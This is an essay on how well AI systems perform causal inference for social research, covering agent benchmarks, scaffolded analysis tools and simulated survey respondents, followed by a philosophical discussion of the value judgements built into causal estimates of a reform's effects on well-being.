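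The models did worst on studies that had found no significant effect. They correctly predicted only 19.16% of these results, compared with 78% of significant increases. This is partly because a study can fail to find an effect either when there is none or when it has too few participants, and a short description of the setting may not include the number of participants. Even so, such a model would too often predict that a ministry's proposed reforms will make a difference, which could lead the ministry to spend money on reforms that change nothing.

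### Giving the model a procedure

Some researchers give the model a fixed procedure to follow, often called scaffolding, instead of relying on its judgement at every step. Shi and colleagues divided the work among seven AI agents, including one to propose a theory, one to turn it into a design, one to run code on invented data and one to criticise the result. With this arrangement, GPT-5.1's score rose from 0.578 to 0.665. *Causal AI Scientist* describes an agent that follows a decision tree to pick a method, checks whether the data fit the method's assumptions and goes back if they do not. On the CauSciBench questions, the agent had the best average across families of models, although some leading models did better with other instructions.

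Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, give a more detailed test of a tool they built at Netflix for studies without random assignment. A person writes the plan, including the list of possible confounders. An AI agent then runs a standard analysis that adjusts for them, and a second agent reviews the results. Two of its checks correspond to problems that affect comparisons between countries:

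- **Balance.** After adjustment, do the people who got the treatment resemble those who did not on everything recorded beforehand?
- **Overlap.** The tool estimates each person's chance of getting the treatment from her characteristics, and if too many people fall outside the range from 10% to 90%, it drops them. It must then warn that the estimate describes only those who remain.

In one case at Netflix, researchers wanted to know whether a new kind of entertainment made subscribers stay longer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working alone, chose a reasonable regression and wrote a polished report. The same model inside the tool found an effect only a quarter as large, because the overlap check showed that the early users were unusual and most subscribers had almost no chance of trying the new product. Nobody knows the true effect, but the smaller estimate rests on a fairer comparison.

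Chou and colleagues then ran the tool on 231 simulated datasets from a 2016 competition, for which the true answers are known. It was about as accurate as the better methods among the 44 that had competed. The reviewing agent marked 39 of the results as unsatisfactory, and those had larger errors than the rest. In a smaller comparison, the scaffolded model recovered the true answer in nine of ten datasets. When the same model had only the plan, a few rows of data and a path to the full file, it invented numbers unrelated to the truth.

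The LaLonde data are a harder test because they come from real people. In the 1970s an American programme gave disadvantaged people work experience by lottery, and it raised their average earnings in 1978 by $1,794. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde replaced the lottery's control group with people from national surveys, to see whether statistical adjustment would recover the experimental answer. The people in the surveys were much better off to begin with, so a simple comparison makes the programme appear to have lowered earnings by $15,205 with one survey and $8,498 with the other.

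Economists have written about this dataset for forty years, so a language model may already know the answer. Chou and colleagues disguised the data by resampling them, renaming the columns and shifting the participants' earnings by a known amount. The model's answers moved by about 80 cents for each dollar of the shift, whereas recited answers would have stayed near the published $1,794. This is a good method for other tests that use famous studies.

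On the disguised data, the tool's typical error was 19% with the easier survey and 52% with the harder one, or about $340 and $930 on the original effect. When the same model wrote its own analysis, its error was often larger than the effect itself. The reviewing agent refused to approve the harder comparison in 19 of 20 repetitions because the two groups overlapped so little. I find these refusals more encouraging than the accuracy, since a bad estimate does less harm when readers know it is bad.

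These researchers were testing their own tool, though, and both tests suit its central assumption that the data include every important confounder. The simulated data do so by construction, and the earnings histories in the LaLonde data capture much of what separated the two groups. Checks of balance and overlap cannot reveal a confounder that is missing from the data, so in a study of democracies that left out trust between strangers, the tool could report a well-balanced comparison and still be wrong.

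### Deciding which experiment to run

So far the models have worked with evidence that somebody else gathered. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models, including the newest, can decide what evidence to gather. It uses simulated systems, such as a greenhouse, a data centre or a hospital ward, whose performance has dropped. An agent has 15 experiments to find out which of about 25 controls will restore it. The names and units are realistic, but the researchers assigned the causal roles at random, so general knowledge is little help. A hidden confounder may distort the records, or a control may improve the reported outcome without improving the true one, much as a reform might change how people answer a survey without changing how their lives go.

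An agent succeeded if its solution achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement and it explained the causes correctly. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of the worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in less than 4%, although it had done best at predicting the results of economic studies.

Many of these failures happened before the agents analyzed any data. Claude Opus 5.5 tested a control that had a real effect, separately from the others, in only 59% of the worlds. The GPT-6 models did so more than 90% of the time, but only about half of their investigations tried a dose or combination that worked. Agents that tried a working solution almost always recommended it.

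A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and tested them in that order found a working solution in 51% of the worlds. GPT-6 Astra found one in 53% when explanations did not count. The program had the advantage of keeping all its data, while an agent saw only its latest result and its own notes unless it reopened the earlier data with code. When the researchers let Astra see its whole history, its success rate rose from 41% to 56%.

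Agents almost always failed in two kinds of world that resemble societies, and no agent solved more than 6% of either kind. In the first, two independent causes had each lowered performance, and the agent had to repair both. In the second, a treatment helped one group and harmed another, so the agent had to work out whom to treat and deal with a second cause. If politicians build both schools and useless monuments before elections, or if a welfare reform helps couples and hurts single parents, an investigator who looks for one cause with one effect will get the answer wrong.

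The models did far better when Chen and colleagues specified the question. With the best arrangement of prompts, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 94% of the time in simulated worlds where it had to list the causes of a variable or choose a treatment that met stated conditions. A procedure designed for these tasks was right 96% of the time. A current system may therefore be a good assistant to a researcher who already knows which comparison she needs.

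*CausalGame* (2026) reports a similar gap between finding a good solution and understanding why it works. Its 30 agents designed experiments in games, collected data and submitted a solution with a written explanation. The best agent reached 68.0% survival, compared with an optimum of 78–85%. Only 5–7% of the sessions earned credit for causal reasoning, because agents sometimes found a good solution by luck without identifying the mechanism that made it work. Such a solution is still useful if the game stays the same, but a government that wants to use a policy in another country needs to know why it worked.

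### Predicting experiments and simulating people

If a model could predict how people would respond, researchers might run fewer experiments. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and about 105,000 participants. They had GPT-4, now a very old model, answer in the role of many imaginary Americans. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, at least as good as that of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have read.

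A model with a high correlation can rank effects but still get their size wrong. If the real effects of three messages are 1, 2 and 3 points, a model that predicts 2, 4 and 6 has a correlation of 1 but doubles every effect. GPT-4's predicted effects were too large on average. The experiments were also brief. Participants read something and answered questions straight afterwards, which is very different from living under a constitution or receiving an income for three years.

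Later work found the same exaggeration in other settings. In 2025 Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou reported repeating 156 psychology and management experiments with participants simulated by three language models. The simulations reproduced roughly three quarters of the main effects, but the effects were usually larger than the human ones. When the original study had found no significant effect, the simulations produced one in more than two thirds of cases. Models that had read about the economic studies made the same kind of mistake, so the problem is not limited to one method.

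Simulating individuals has proved harder than simulating group averages. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of survey participants from each person's earlier answers to some 500 questions, then compared the twins with the originals in 19 new studies. On average, the twins' answers correlated with the originals' at only about 0.2. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) reported better results from simulations based on two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans. These simulations matched participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. The two studies used different questions and measures of success, so their results conflict less than they appear to. Reproducing someone's answers to familiar survey questions is probably easier than predicting their response to a new experiment.

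Publication bias could produce the exaggeration. Suppose governments try 100 reforms, of which 40 help and 60 do nothing, and researchers publish 36 of the successes and 12 of the failures. Someone who learns only from the 48 published studies will expect 75% of reforms to help, although only 40% do. A model that predicts every reform will help would get a good score, 75%, on a benchmark made from those studies. EconCausal has this limitation, since its answers come from leading journals. Hewitt and his colleagues partly avoided it by including unpublished studies.

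Models also learn from the many descriptions people write of groups such as conservatives, teenagers or the poor, some of which come from people who dislike the group or have never met its members. A model that answers as a poor single mother may draw on these descriptions as much as on what single mothers have written, and so give a stereotyped answer. Training can distort the answers further, because companies usually adjust their models to be helpful and reasonable, whereas real respondents are often bored, inconsistent or rude.

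Historical subjects make the problem worse. Slaveholders wrote most of the surviving records about slaves, so a model that answers as an enslaved woman in Jamaica in 1820 would have to rely heavily on their accounts of people like her. If it answered that she was content, that would be poor evidence that she was. A naturalist wants facts about how lives went to correct received opinion, and a simulation built from received opinion can't do that. Such a simulation may still help a researcher find confusing questions in a survey before sending it to real people.

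Simulations are also limited by the date of their data. A model trained mainly on text from before a reform can provide only a guess about how the reform will change what people expect. Old relations often stop holding because expectations change, as happened with the relation between inflation and unemployment.

### What better AI could add to the evidence

Better AI systems would ease some of the practical limits on social research, starting with how many records researchers can read. A system that can read old handwriting could go through the surviving crew lists, parish registers and court records of many countries and link the same person across them, as Thomas Clarkson did by hand for the crews of slave ships. It could also trace the figures in existing datasets back to their sources, as Albouy did with the settler death rates, provided people check a sample of what it reports.

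AI could also find more natural experiments. Nobody has read every municipal code for rules that change at 1,500 residents, or every parliamentary record for tied votes. An agent could do much of this reading, then check whether towns cluster just above a population threshold. But the more thresholds it tests, the more will seem to have an effect by chance, so researchers would have to report the whole search, as they would when an agent's instructions include a belief about the answer.

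Checking assumptions is tedious, and people often skip it. If a journal ran Conley and Kelly's simple controls for location on every submission, along with tests for weak instruments and for differences in earlier trends, readers would learn of a study's weaknesses before its findings entered textbooks.

Agents can already do the arithmetic for planning an experiment. Suppose satisfaction varies between villages with a standard deviation of one point and a reform raises it by 0.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the 5% level, a study needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570 villages in each group. A funder who sees that figure will not pay for a study of 49 villages, but might pay for a study of a different question. The results on choosing experiments suggest that people should still decide which question to ask, at least for now.

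Even a system that designed every study perfectly would have only a few independent changes of regime to learn from, and it could not measure trust in 1850 if nobody left any trace of it. When the records cannot settle a question, a system that says so might score badly on a benchmark that expects a single number.

New data would help more, and AI might make them cheaper to collect. Park's team based its simulations on interviews conducted by an AI. A similar system could interview people in languages that survey firms seldom cover, and return to the same people every year. It could also ask why they rated their life a 6, which might show whether a reform had changed their circumstances or only their standards. But people who fear their government may not answer honestly, whether the interviewer is an AI or a human.

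## The value judgements inside a causal estimate

Even if an AI system overcame all these limits and could predict exactly how a reform would affect everyone, somebody would still have to decide how to summarise the results. For example, a hypothetical reform might raise the well-being of 60 people by 1 point, leave 30 as they were and lower the well-being of 10 people by 4 points.

| Question about the reform | Answer |
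|---|---|
| What is the average change? | (60 × 1 + 30 × 0 − 10 × 4) / 100 = +0.2 |
| What happens to the median person, if everyone lines up from the biggest loss to the biggest gain? | +1 |
| What happens to the worst-affected group? | −4 |
| What is the average if the three groups count equally? | (1 + 0 − 4) / 3 = −1 |
| What is the average if the survey leaves out the 10 people who lost? | 60 / 90 = +0.67 |

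All five figures are correct, so a minister who wanted the reform could truthfully quote +1 and an opponent could truthfully quote −4. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, ask researchers to state their estimand precisely and independently of any statistical model. If everyone did this, readers would see which of the five questions a study had answered, but they would still have to decide which one matters for judging the reform.

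### Whose lives count, and for how much

The figure of +0.67 could arise because the 10 people emigrated. A treasury that answers only to residents might consider it the right figure, but a naturalist who ties goodness to human flourishing has no obvious reason to exclude emigrants.

Immigration raises the same problem in reverse. Suppose 100 residents have a life satisfaction of 6, and a new law admits 25 people whose satisfaction rises from 3 to 5 when they arrive. The national average falls from 6 to 5.8, although 25 people are better off and nobody is worse off. A researcher who reports a fall of 0.2 has treated the country as the thing that fares well or badly.

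If the 10 people died, the researcher would have to decide how to count them. *Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands*, a paper on medical trials, points out that some analyses estimate the effect in a hypothetical setting where patients never die. Such an analysis of the reform would estimate how the 10 would have fared had they lived. Another approach is to give death a score, perhaps 0 out of 10. That treats being dead as equal to living the worst life on the scale, which some people would dispute.

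Weighing people against one another is also a moral choice. The mean assumes that a gain of one point for each of four people makes up for a loss of four points for one person. Someone who thinks losses matter more can multiply them by a weight *w*. The reform then does good on balance if 60 is more than 40*w*, so *w* must be below 1.5. Even someone who knew all the reform's effects could not tell from them whether *w* should be 1.4 or 1.6. It may also matter which 10 people lose. Many people would give extra weight to losses among those who were already the unhappiest, and very little to the losses of slaveholders whose slaves had been freed.

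Counting the three groups equally looks odd in this example, but researchers do something similar whenever they run a regression with one observation per country. Iceland's 400,000 people then count as much as India's 1.4 billion.

Some weights come from the statistical method, without anyone choosing them. Suppose a very large survey contains the three groups in the same proportions. Only a tenth of the people who gain from the reform have come under it so far, compared with half of the people in the other two groups. A researcher runs a regression with a constant for each group, which deals with the confounding. The regression weights each group by its size, multiplied by the share under the reform and by the share not under it. The weights are 60 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.4, 30 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5 and 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the estimate is

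(5.4 × 1 + 7.5 × 0 − 2.5 × 4) / 15.4 ≈ −0.3

The average effect is +0.2, but the estimate indicates harm because the regression gives more weight to groups in which people can be compared more precisely. The researcher's arithmetic is correct, but she has let the regression's weights determine how much each person's life counts in the estimate.

### Compared with what, for how long and by which route

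Whether a reform looks good depends on what it is compared with. Suppose the government could spend the same money on a different reform that raises everyone's well-being by 0.3 points. The original reform is 0.2 points better than doing nothing but 0.1 points worse than this alternative, so a researcher who compares it only with doing nothing makes it look better.

The choice of comparison can also determine who counts as a loser. When Parliament compensated slaveholders for their losses in 1833, it measured those losses against a baseline in which they owned people. If the baseline had been the freedom the slaves were entitled to, the slaveholders would have owed them money.

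The length of the study matters because gains and losses may not last equally long. Suppose the 60 people get used to their gain after five years and feel no better than before, while the 10 people's loss is permanent. Total well-being is then 20 points higher in each of the first five years and 40 points lower in each later year. A five-year study finds a total gain of 100 points, and a ten-year study finds a total loss of 100. Someone who discounts later well-being could still favour the reform over ten years, but only at a rate of about 15% a year or more.

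Finally, the researcher has to decide which causal routes count as part of the effect, as with wealth in the democracy-first history. Whether to hold a mediator fixed can depend on who is responsible for it. Suppose the 10 people lose 4 points because they lose their jobs, and 3 of those points come from lost earnings, which the government could replace. With everyone's earnings held fixed, the average effect is (60 − 10) / 100 = +0.5. A government that intends to replace the earnings should use this figure. If the government doesn't replace them, the average effect is +0.2, and a minister who still quotes +0.5 is assuming that the government isn't responsible for the lost earnings.

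### When one mistake is worse than the other

Researchers rarely know effects exactly, so they also have to decide how much evidence is enough. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this decision requires a value judgement. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, and how sure we should be before accepting it depends on how bad it would be to accept it wrongly. Rudner thought we should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

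Suppose a government plans to cut a heating allowance for old people and asks researchers whether the cut is harmless. If they say yes and are wrong, 100 people die. If they say no and are wrong, the government keeps paying an allowance that does no good, and the wasted money could have saved 5 lives elsewhere. Let *p* be the probability that the cut would kill. Warning the government is the better choice when

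100 × *p* > 5 × (1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 5/105, or about 4.8%.

If the two mistakes were equally costly, the threshold would be 50%.

Now suppose the researchers think the chance of harm is 50% before they start. Their study is small, with a 30% chance of detecting the harm if it exists and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it does not. They find no significant effect. The chance that the cut would kill is now

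(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 42%.

The risk is nearly nine times the threshold for a warning, even though the finding is "no significant effect on mortality." The usual 5% test limits false alarms without taking into account how many people die when a real effect is missed.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the 42% and leave the decision to ministers. For the heating allowance, this would be a clear improvement on reporting "no significant effect". Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 42% has to accept that 42% is the right probability, but a mistake about the probability is likely to matter less when readers can see the number.

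Heather Douglas strengthened Rudner's case in 2000 by looking at judgements that enter the data before anyone calculates a probability. One of her examples was research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists had to decide whether borderline slides of rat liver showed tumours, and different readings of the same slides gave different counts. Calling doubtful slides cancerous risks needless regulation, and calling them healthy risks leaving people exposed. A social researcher makes a similar judgement when she decides whether cold caused an unexplained death after the cut.

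Inductive risk affects what researchers should say about the cut, but it doesn't change the cut's effects. It therefore threatens a naturalist's view less than choices about weights do, since two researchers with different thresholds for accepting a claim still disagree about a fact that better evidence could settle.

### Terms that already evaluate

To test the causal claim that long commutes lower well-being, a researcher needs a view about what well-being is. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls such claims mixed. A mixed claim is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, political, aesthetic or prudential judgement, where "prudential" means concerning what is good for a person.

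Psychologists mostly work with one of three accounts of well-being. Some identify it with a balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings, others with satisfaction with one's life, and others with functioning well, which includes competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. Each account rules out some findings. Alexandrova points out that researchers who measure only feelings can't find that a tortured artist's life is going well, however much the artist endorses it, and those who measure life satisfaction can't find that a constant complainer's life is going well.

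The choice of measure can affect policy. Alexandrova cites Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton's 2010 paper "High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being". On those results, whether raising high incomes further makes people's lives go better depends on the measure. Kahneman later co-wrote a reanalysis which found that happiness kept rising with income for most people, so the two measures may disagree less than the title suggests. Still, the 2010 results show why nobody can assume that they will agree.

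Causal claims about institutions can involve value judgements about the cause as well as the outcome. One example is "democracy makes lives go better". Swiss men could vote in national elections from 1848, but Swiss women could not until 1971. A researcher who counts a country as democratic when most men can vote will study what happened around 1848, while one who also requires votes for women will study what happened around 1971. Choosing between these dates requires judging whether a government that denies the vote to half of all adults can count as rule by the people.

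Research on divorce involves similar choices. Researchers who regard divorce only as a loss will look for shock and loneliness soon afterwards, while those who also regard it as a transformation will follow people for years to see how they cope. Elizabeth Anderson has used this research as a case study of how values shape what scientists look for.

Alexandrova worries that scientists may fail to notice such judgements, or may impose them on people who have good reasons to reject them. A British Treasury economist told a civil servant she spoke to, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" Cost-benefit analysis usually measures a gain by what people would pay for it. Suppose each of the 60 people who gain from the reform would pay $100 for it, and each of the 10 who lose is poor and would pay only $300 to stop it. The reform passes this test by $6,000 to $3,000, although each loss,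 in points of well-being, is four times as large as each gain.

Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, doubts that mixed claims are special. He thinks the values behind them direct researchers towards one subject and away from another, as values in science have long been known to do. He adds that we can treat defining terms as a step before the science starts. Whether the science then contains values depends partly on what we decide to call science. That question matters less to a naturalist, who needs the definition to be right wherever it comes from.

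### Which condition gets called the cause

Suppose a government exports grain during a drought and 1,000 people starve, but nobody would have starved from the drought or the exports alone. The exports caused 1,000 deaths compared with keeping the grain, and the drought caused 1,000 deaths compared with normal rain. These effects add up to 2,000 deaths, but only 1,000 people died, so we cannot use causal estimates to divide the blame. Mill thought that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produce it, and that we have no philosophical right to single out one of them.

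People often single out one cause of an event, and their moral views affect which one they choose. In one experiment, Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser asked people to imagine a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take the pens, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice, both take them. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none when she needs to write down an important message. Participants agreed much more strongly that the professor had caused the problem than that the assistant had, although both had taken a pen.

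Hitchcock and Knobe's *Cause and Norm* (2009) explains such results by proposing that norms affect which alternatives to the facts seem relevant, and that people base their causal judgements on those alternatives. Norms here include both what usually happens and what ought to happen. People more readily imagine the professor obeying the rule than the assistant not doing something she was allowed to do. Other philosophers and psychologists think that participants take "caused" to mean something like "was to blame for", in which case norms affect how people use the word but not their view of the causal facts.

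The historical record contains many causal judgements of this kind. After the Jamaican revolt of 1831, many planters blamed Baptist missionaries, while opponents of slavery blamed slavery. The planters saw slavery as normal and the preaching as an intrusion. Both sides could have agreed that the revolt needed both grievances and people able to organise it. A system that learned history from the planters' letters might learn their idea of what is normal along with the facts.

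Norms of this kind distort a causal estimate less than the choice of weights does. Once a researcher has specified the arrangement, the alternative and the outcome, the size of the effect does not depend on which arrangement seems abnormal. These norms matter more when she decides what to study. For example, someone who considers slavery normal will study how missionaries affect slave unrest.

### Is learning ethics from effects circular?

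These choices suggest an argument against the naturalist's whole project:

1. Naturalists want to learn which arrangements are good from findings about how arrangements affect people's flourishing.
2. To reach such a finding, a researcher has to decide what flourishing is, whose flourishing counts, how to weigh one person's against another's and what to compare the arrangement with.
3. These decisions are value judgements, and they can determine whether the finding favours the arrangement.
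4. A finding cannot support a value judgement that the researcher had to assume in order to reach it.
5. So findings about effects cannot teach naturalists the most basic part of ethics, which they have to know already.

One response is to state the value judgements as conditions in the finding. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, distinguished in 1961 between endorsing an ideal and estimating how far something meets it. A researcher can make the estimate without endorsing the ideal by saying, "If well-being is life satisfaction and everyone counts equally, the reform raised well-being by 0.2 points." Whether this statement is true does not depend on whether she accepts the conditions.

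Alexandrova objects that researchers would still have to choose which conditions to study. Philosophers and religious traditions have proposed many accounts of well-being, including knowledge of God, and nobody can test them all. Even three measures of well-being, two populations, three ways of weighting, two comparisons and two time periods would give 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 conditional findings about a single reform. She also argues that value judgements recur throughout a study. Researchers who define well-being as authentic happiness, for example, have to decide what makes happiness authentic.

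Peters replies that researchers could use the account that most people in the community accept, or report how many people accept each one. They could also pick an account because nobody has studied it yet. These are good answers for a scientist who wants to stay neutral, and they avoid the circle because the finding no longer assumes that the chosen account is right. But the naturalist wants to know whether the reform was good, and can't learn that from a finding that is conditional on an account without knowing whether the account is true.

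Some findings hold whichever conditions one accepts. Alexandrova hopes that good measures of child well-being are like this, because they capture what helps children grow up happier, healthier and better connected to others, which every major account of well-being values. The verdict on the invented reform does depend on the conditions, since it changes when losses count 1.5 times as much as gains. But the government could tax the 60 people who gain, so that each gained only 0.3 points, and use the money to make sure that the 10 lost nothing. The reform would then be judged beneficial under any weights that counted the 60 at all, even if a survey missed the 10. Looking for robust results may therefore help people design better reforms as well as judge them.

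The slave trade passes the test too, as long as the captives count. The trade could still come out as good under a weighting that ignored them, so a naturalist has to exclude that weighting as unreasonable, which is a value judgement. The argument is still circular, but less so. Hardly anyone now disputes that the captives count, but John Newton failed to make that judgement.

Boyd would accept that the reasoning is circular in a sense but deny that this is a problem, because all science works this way. Scientists use theories to design experiments and to build and correct instruments. This works if their initial theories are close enough to the truth, because new findings then improve the theories, and better theories improve the methods. In his example, the seventeenth-century theory that matter consists of tiny corpuscles was wrong about almost everything but right that chemical properties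 depend on those particles, and chemists could build on that.

Research on orphanages shows that value assumptions can improve in the same way, which casts doubt on the fourth premise of the circularity argument. The foundling home that Spitz studied was clean and fed its babies, but anyone who cared about children's survival and development could see that something was missing. According to Alexandrova, developmental psychologists now regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they know what institutions do to orphans. They started with a few values, used them to collect findings, and ended with a richer idea of what is good for children. *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being* calls such approaches coherentist because they work from philosophical theories and data at the same time. A finding may not be able to support all the assumptions behind it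 at once, but it can lead people to revise some in light of the others.

Boyd's answer depends on people having started with roughly true moral beliefs. He thinks this is easier to explain than the success of chemistry, since evolution would have made us fairly good at recognising our own needs and those of others. That is plausible for recognising needs, but much less so for judging how much a stranger's needs count, because evolution gave us strong reasons to favour our relatives and allies. Facts can still help here. Defenders of slavery often claimed that Africans felt less than Europeans did, and evidence can refute that claim, though not the view of someone who admits that strangers suffer just as much and doesn't care.

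Railton offers some support for Boyd. He argues that evidence alone cannot force anyone to accept a scientific claim either, because what it is rational for people to believe depends partly on what they want. He denies that this makes science subjective, since a belief can be warranted by the reliable process that produced it, whatever the believer's aims. To extend this argument to the weights, a naturalist would need a reliable process for finding out how much each person counts. Chemists can check a theory by seeing whether the reaction it predicts happens, but nobody has an equally independent check on whether *w* should be 1.4 or 1.6.

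Alexandrova proposes handling the remaining disagreements in public. Researchers should state the values in their measures, then check whether the result holds under other reasonable values. If it doesn't, scholars of well-being, the researchers, officials who will use the results and a representative sample of the people affected should deliberate over the choice. Her model is a consultation by Britain's Office for National Statistics between 2010 and 2012, which asked the public what a measure of national well-being should include. The resulting measure combines people's own ratings with figures such as life expectancy. A long list avoids arguments over what to include, but it leaves open how many years of life expectancy would make up for a fall in happiness.

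Alexandrova admits that such exercises would be expensive and might not work. Peters thinks that clearly stated conditions already prevent scientists from hiding or imposing values. Conditions do make the values visible, but a ministry still has to act on one measure, and the people affected have a claim to be heard about which one. Consulting them gives the public a reason to trust the choice. Alexandrova leaves open whether moral claims state facts. A realist would add that a fair consultation can reach the wrong answer, and that including everyone affected is a good rule because everyone affected counts. The consultation can't establish that everyone counts, because its organisers have to assume it when deciding whom to invite.

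### What an AI system inherits

An AI system that estimates the effects of a reform has to make the same choices, and many of them are already built into its data. If a survey leaves out prisoners and emigrants, the system's average will too, unless it finds data on them elsewhere. If the survey covers only life satisfaction, life satisfaction becomes the measure of a good life. A dataset that dates Swiss democracy from 1848 counts Switzerland as a democracy for more than a century in which women could not vote in federal elections.

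The person giving the instructions makes other choices, often by leaving things out. The question "Did the reform work?" doesn't specify a population, weighting, comparison or period. Asking "Did it benefit residents over five years, compared with doing nothing?" settles most of these, and in the examples above nearly every one of those choices makes the reform look better. Instructions can also affect the result by giving an agent an opinion, as the experiments with the immigration data showed.

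The designers influence what the system does when its data and instructions don't settle a question. If they reward it for giving a single confident figure, it will probably report the mean. Most published studies report the mean, and a randomised experiment can estimate it but not the median person's gain. Designers also affect how the system handles inductive risk. If they train it not to alarm people, it will warn a government about the heating allowance only at a higher probability of harm. If they train it to mention every possible danger, it will warn at a lower probability, and ministers may learn to ignore its warnings.

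Two systems could therefore estimate the same effect of the reform on each of the 100 people and still give opposite advice, and more data about the reform would not resolve the difference. A system designed to raise average well-being would recommend the reform, while one designed to protect people from large losses would reject it.

A system could also compute all 72 versions in a few minutes and show a minister which choices change the sign of the estimate. This would make it much harder to present +1 or −4 as the only answer. But somebody has to choose the versions, and if they cover only people who still live in the country, none of the 72 will include those who left.
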